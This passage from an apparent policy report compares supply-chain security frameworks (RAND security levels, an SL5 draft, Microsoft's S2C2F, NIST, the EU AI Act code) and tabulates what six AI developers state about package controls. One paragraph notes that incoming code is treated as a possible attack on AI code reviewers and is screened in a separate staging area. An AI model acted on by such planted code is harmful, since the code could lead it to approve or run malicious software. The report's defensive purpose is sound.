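SL3 also requires any supplier whose code could access sensitive material to have "security commensurate with that of the organization", which open-source packages can hardly meet. A volunteer who maintains arraykit can't match the security of a large AI developer. The rule is best read as requiring the company to make up the difference itself by reviewing the code, building it and limiting what it can access.

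At SL4, the main training frameworks are also a problem. RAND warns that "popular ML platforms likely would not pass a strict review" because they have so many dependencies, and that securing them or writing its own would take a company a very large effort. RAND also tells companies to verify the whole dependency tree, because an SLSA level doesn't cover dependencies. For shardloader, this means 25 checks instead of one.

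RAND says its security levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. An auditor can therefore treat a missing SL2 measure as a clear weakness, but a company that rejects an SL4 measure may have a reasonable argument.

A later RAND report extends the approach from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and conversations. Laptops also matter more here, because malware on an engineer's laptop could well copy the training code even if it never reaches the weights.

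Thiergart and colleagues have started to turn SL5 into detailed controls that they hope companies can adopt by 2028 or 2029. Their draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so it covers software packages less than its title suggests. It does treat incoming code as a possible attack on AI reviewers. All data from outside, including code, must stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, and people review what the screening flags. The company must also record which version of the detector screened each item, so that it can rescan old items when the detector improves. This rule would be useful for packages at any security level, because a newer detector may catch attacks that an older one missed.

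According to the draft, current detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it states that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

### Microsoft's framework

S2C2F, the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework, deals specifically with how companies use open-source code, and it is the easiest of these documents to turn into a checklist. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* divides its 25 requirements into four levels:

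| Level | New requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Use package managers, keep a local copy of each package, keep an inventory |
| 2 | 7 | Check file integrity, automate updates, have an incident response plan |
| 3 | 6 | Scan for malware, enforce provenance, allow packages only from a curated feed |
| 4 | 6 | Rebuild packages on trusted infrastructure, sign the results, make private fixes |

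Microsoft recommends Level 3 as the goal and calls Level 4 an "aspirational North Star". At Level 3, all 25 of the researcher's packages would come from the curated feed after a malware scan. Level 4 would also require rebuilding them from source.

A checklist like this can misjudge a company that works differently. Google copies source code into its own tree and builds from there, so read literally, the checklist might fail it on the first requirement, "use package managers", even though Google does much of what Level 4 is meant to achieve. An auditor should ask what threat each requirement addresses and whether the company has dealt with it another way. OpenSSF's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) Project*, the framework's current home, lists real threats and the requirements that address them, and describes a process for assessing a company's level.

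An auditor with time to check only a few defensive tasks could start with the list by Hamer and colleagues, which ranks tasks by how much they help against current attack techniques. The researchers also found 12 techniques that the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ attacks had in common.

### Which rules are binding

RAND's levels, the SL5 draft and S2C2F are all voluntary. So is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, unless a contract requires it. Under NIST's framework, a company checks that outside components, including open-source ones, meet its own requirements for as long as it uses them, and this includes later versions. A company with weak requirements could easily satisfy this part of the framework.

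The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify how they should handle packages. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to naming the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders, and to choosing security measures to match. In 2025 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

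A regulator following the code's approach could ask a company that intends to withstand criminal groups how it would stop a malicious release, like those of LiteLLM, from reaching a machine that holds model weights.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), has published a technical advisory on using package managers securely. NIST has drafted guidance on the security of AI data centres and took comments until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the draft may influence federal purchasing requirements, in which case suppliers to the US government would have to follow parts of it.

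### What six companies have stated

The table gives the date of each public statement that has one. "None found" means we found no public statement about the control, but the company may still have it. "Not covered" means the comparison leaves out the company's statements on that control.

| Control | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Licences and owners, with a separate security review (undated) | Automatic scoring, with people checking flagged packages (Socket, undated) | Provenance checks on new packages, in rollout (May 2026) | Automatic malware and name checks (undated) | Not covered | Not covered |
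| Cooldown | None found | None found | In rollout (May 2026) | Quarantine for new versions (undated) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Internal mirror | Advice to customers only | None found | One in its research environment (July 2026) | 83% of pipelines can't reach unapproved sources (July 2026) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Vendoring | Yes, in a shared tree (undated) | None found | None found | None found | Yes (April 2026) | Not covered |
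| Isolated builds | Bazel, based on its internal tool (2015) | None found | None found | Network isolation 89% complete (November 2025) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Admission control | Checks source and build record (May 2024) | Checks packages (2025) | Limits privileges and network access (2024) | None found | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laptops and agents | None found | Remote machines with limited connections for agents (2026) | Managed installer settings, in rollout (May 2026) | None found | Not covered | Not covered |

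The table's entries aren't equally reliable. Google's come mostly from detailed engineering documents, while Anthropic's entry on package review comes from a supplier's case study. OpenAI disclosed several of its controls only because attackers had exploited their absence. A company with no public incident may look better or worse than OpenAI simply because it has had less to explain.

General security statements are of little help in judging a developer's controls. In a document for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promises to keep investing in defences against supply-chain risks, but doesn't name any controls for outside packages. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* is more specific. It presents Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA as the company's approach, and covers tampering with datasets and models as well as code.

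Microsoft's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F)* states that the company has used the framework since 2019. It doesn't state which of the four levels Microsoft has reached, and a company that had reached only Level 1 could truthfully say it uses the framework.

Microsoft is the only company in the table that has published figures for what share of its builds a control covers. None of the statements includes the number of overrides or the time needed to remove a bad package from every machine. A regulator could usefully request both figures, because companies already need them internally and could share them without helping an attacker much.

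### What outsiders can check in public code

AI developers publish some of their code, mainly client libraries, command-line tools and research projects. Anyone can inspect the settings in those repositories:

| What to look for | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Versions and hashes for every dependency | The build may ignore the file |
| Build actions | A full commit hash after each action's name | The action may download other packages when it runs |
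| Cooldown | A setting such as `exclude-newer` or minimumReleaseAge | The company may set it elsewhere, or a tool may apply one by default |
| Releases | Provenance that names the expected repository and workflow | An attacker who controls the real pipeline gets valid provenance too |

An outsider can check the build actions by opening the files in a repository's `.github/workflows` folder and counting the lines that begin with `uses:`. If 18 of 24 outside actions have a full commit hash, the project has pinned 75%. The risk from the other six depends on the workflows that use them. An unpinned action in a workflow that only checks spelling is a small risk, but one in the workflow that publishes releases could give an attacker the project's publishing credentials.

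A control may be in place even if no setting for it is visible. A project that uses Dependabot, for example, may have the default cooldown without configuring it. A library also has good reason to accept a range of versions, because exact pins would cause conflicts in the programs that use it. Its own tests and releases can still use a lockfile.

These files change often, so an inspector should record the date and the commit she looked at. Their history also shows when a project added a cooldown, and whether it did so before or after an attack such as the one on Axios.

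Even a thorough inspection of a company's public repositories reveals little about its internal practice. Training code is usually private, as are the settings on the package mirror, the laptops and the cluster. A company with excellent public repositories could still let researchers install anything on a machine that holds weights, while a company with a neglected public demo could run a very strict training cluster. A loose tag in a public release workflow is solid evidence of a weakness in that project, and the company should fix it. To judge the cluster, a regulator would need to see the results of a drill and the override log.
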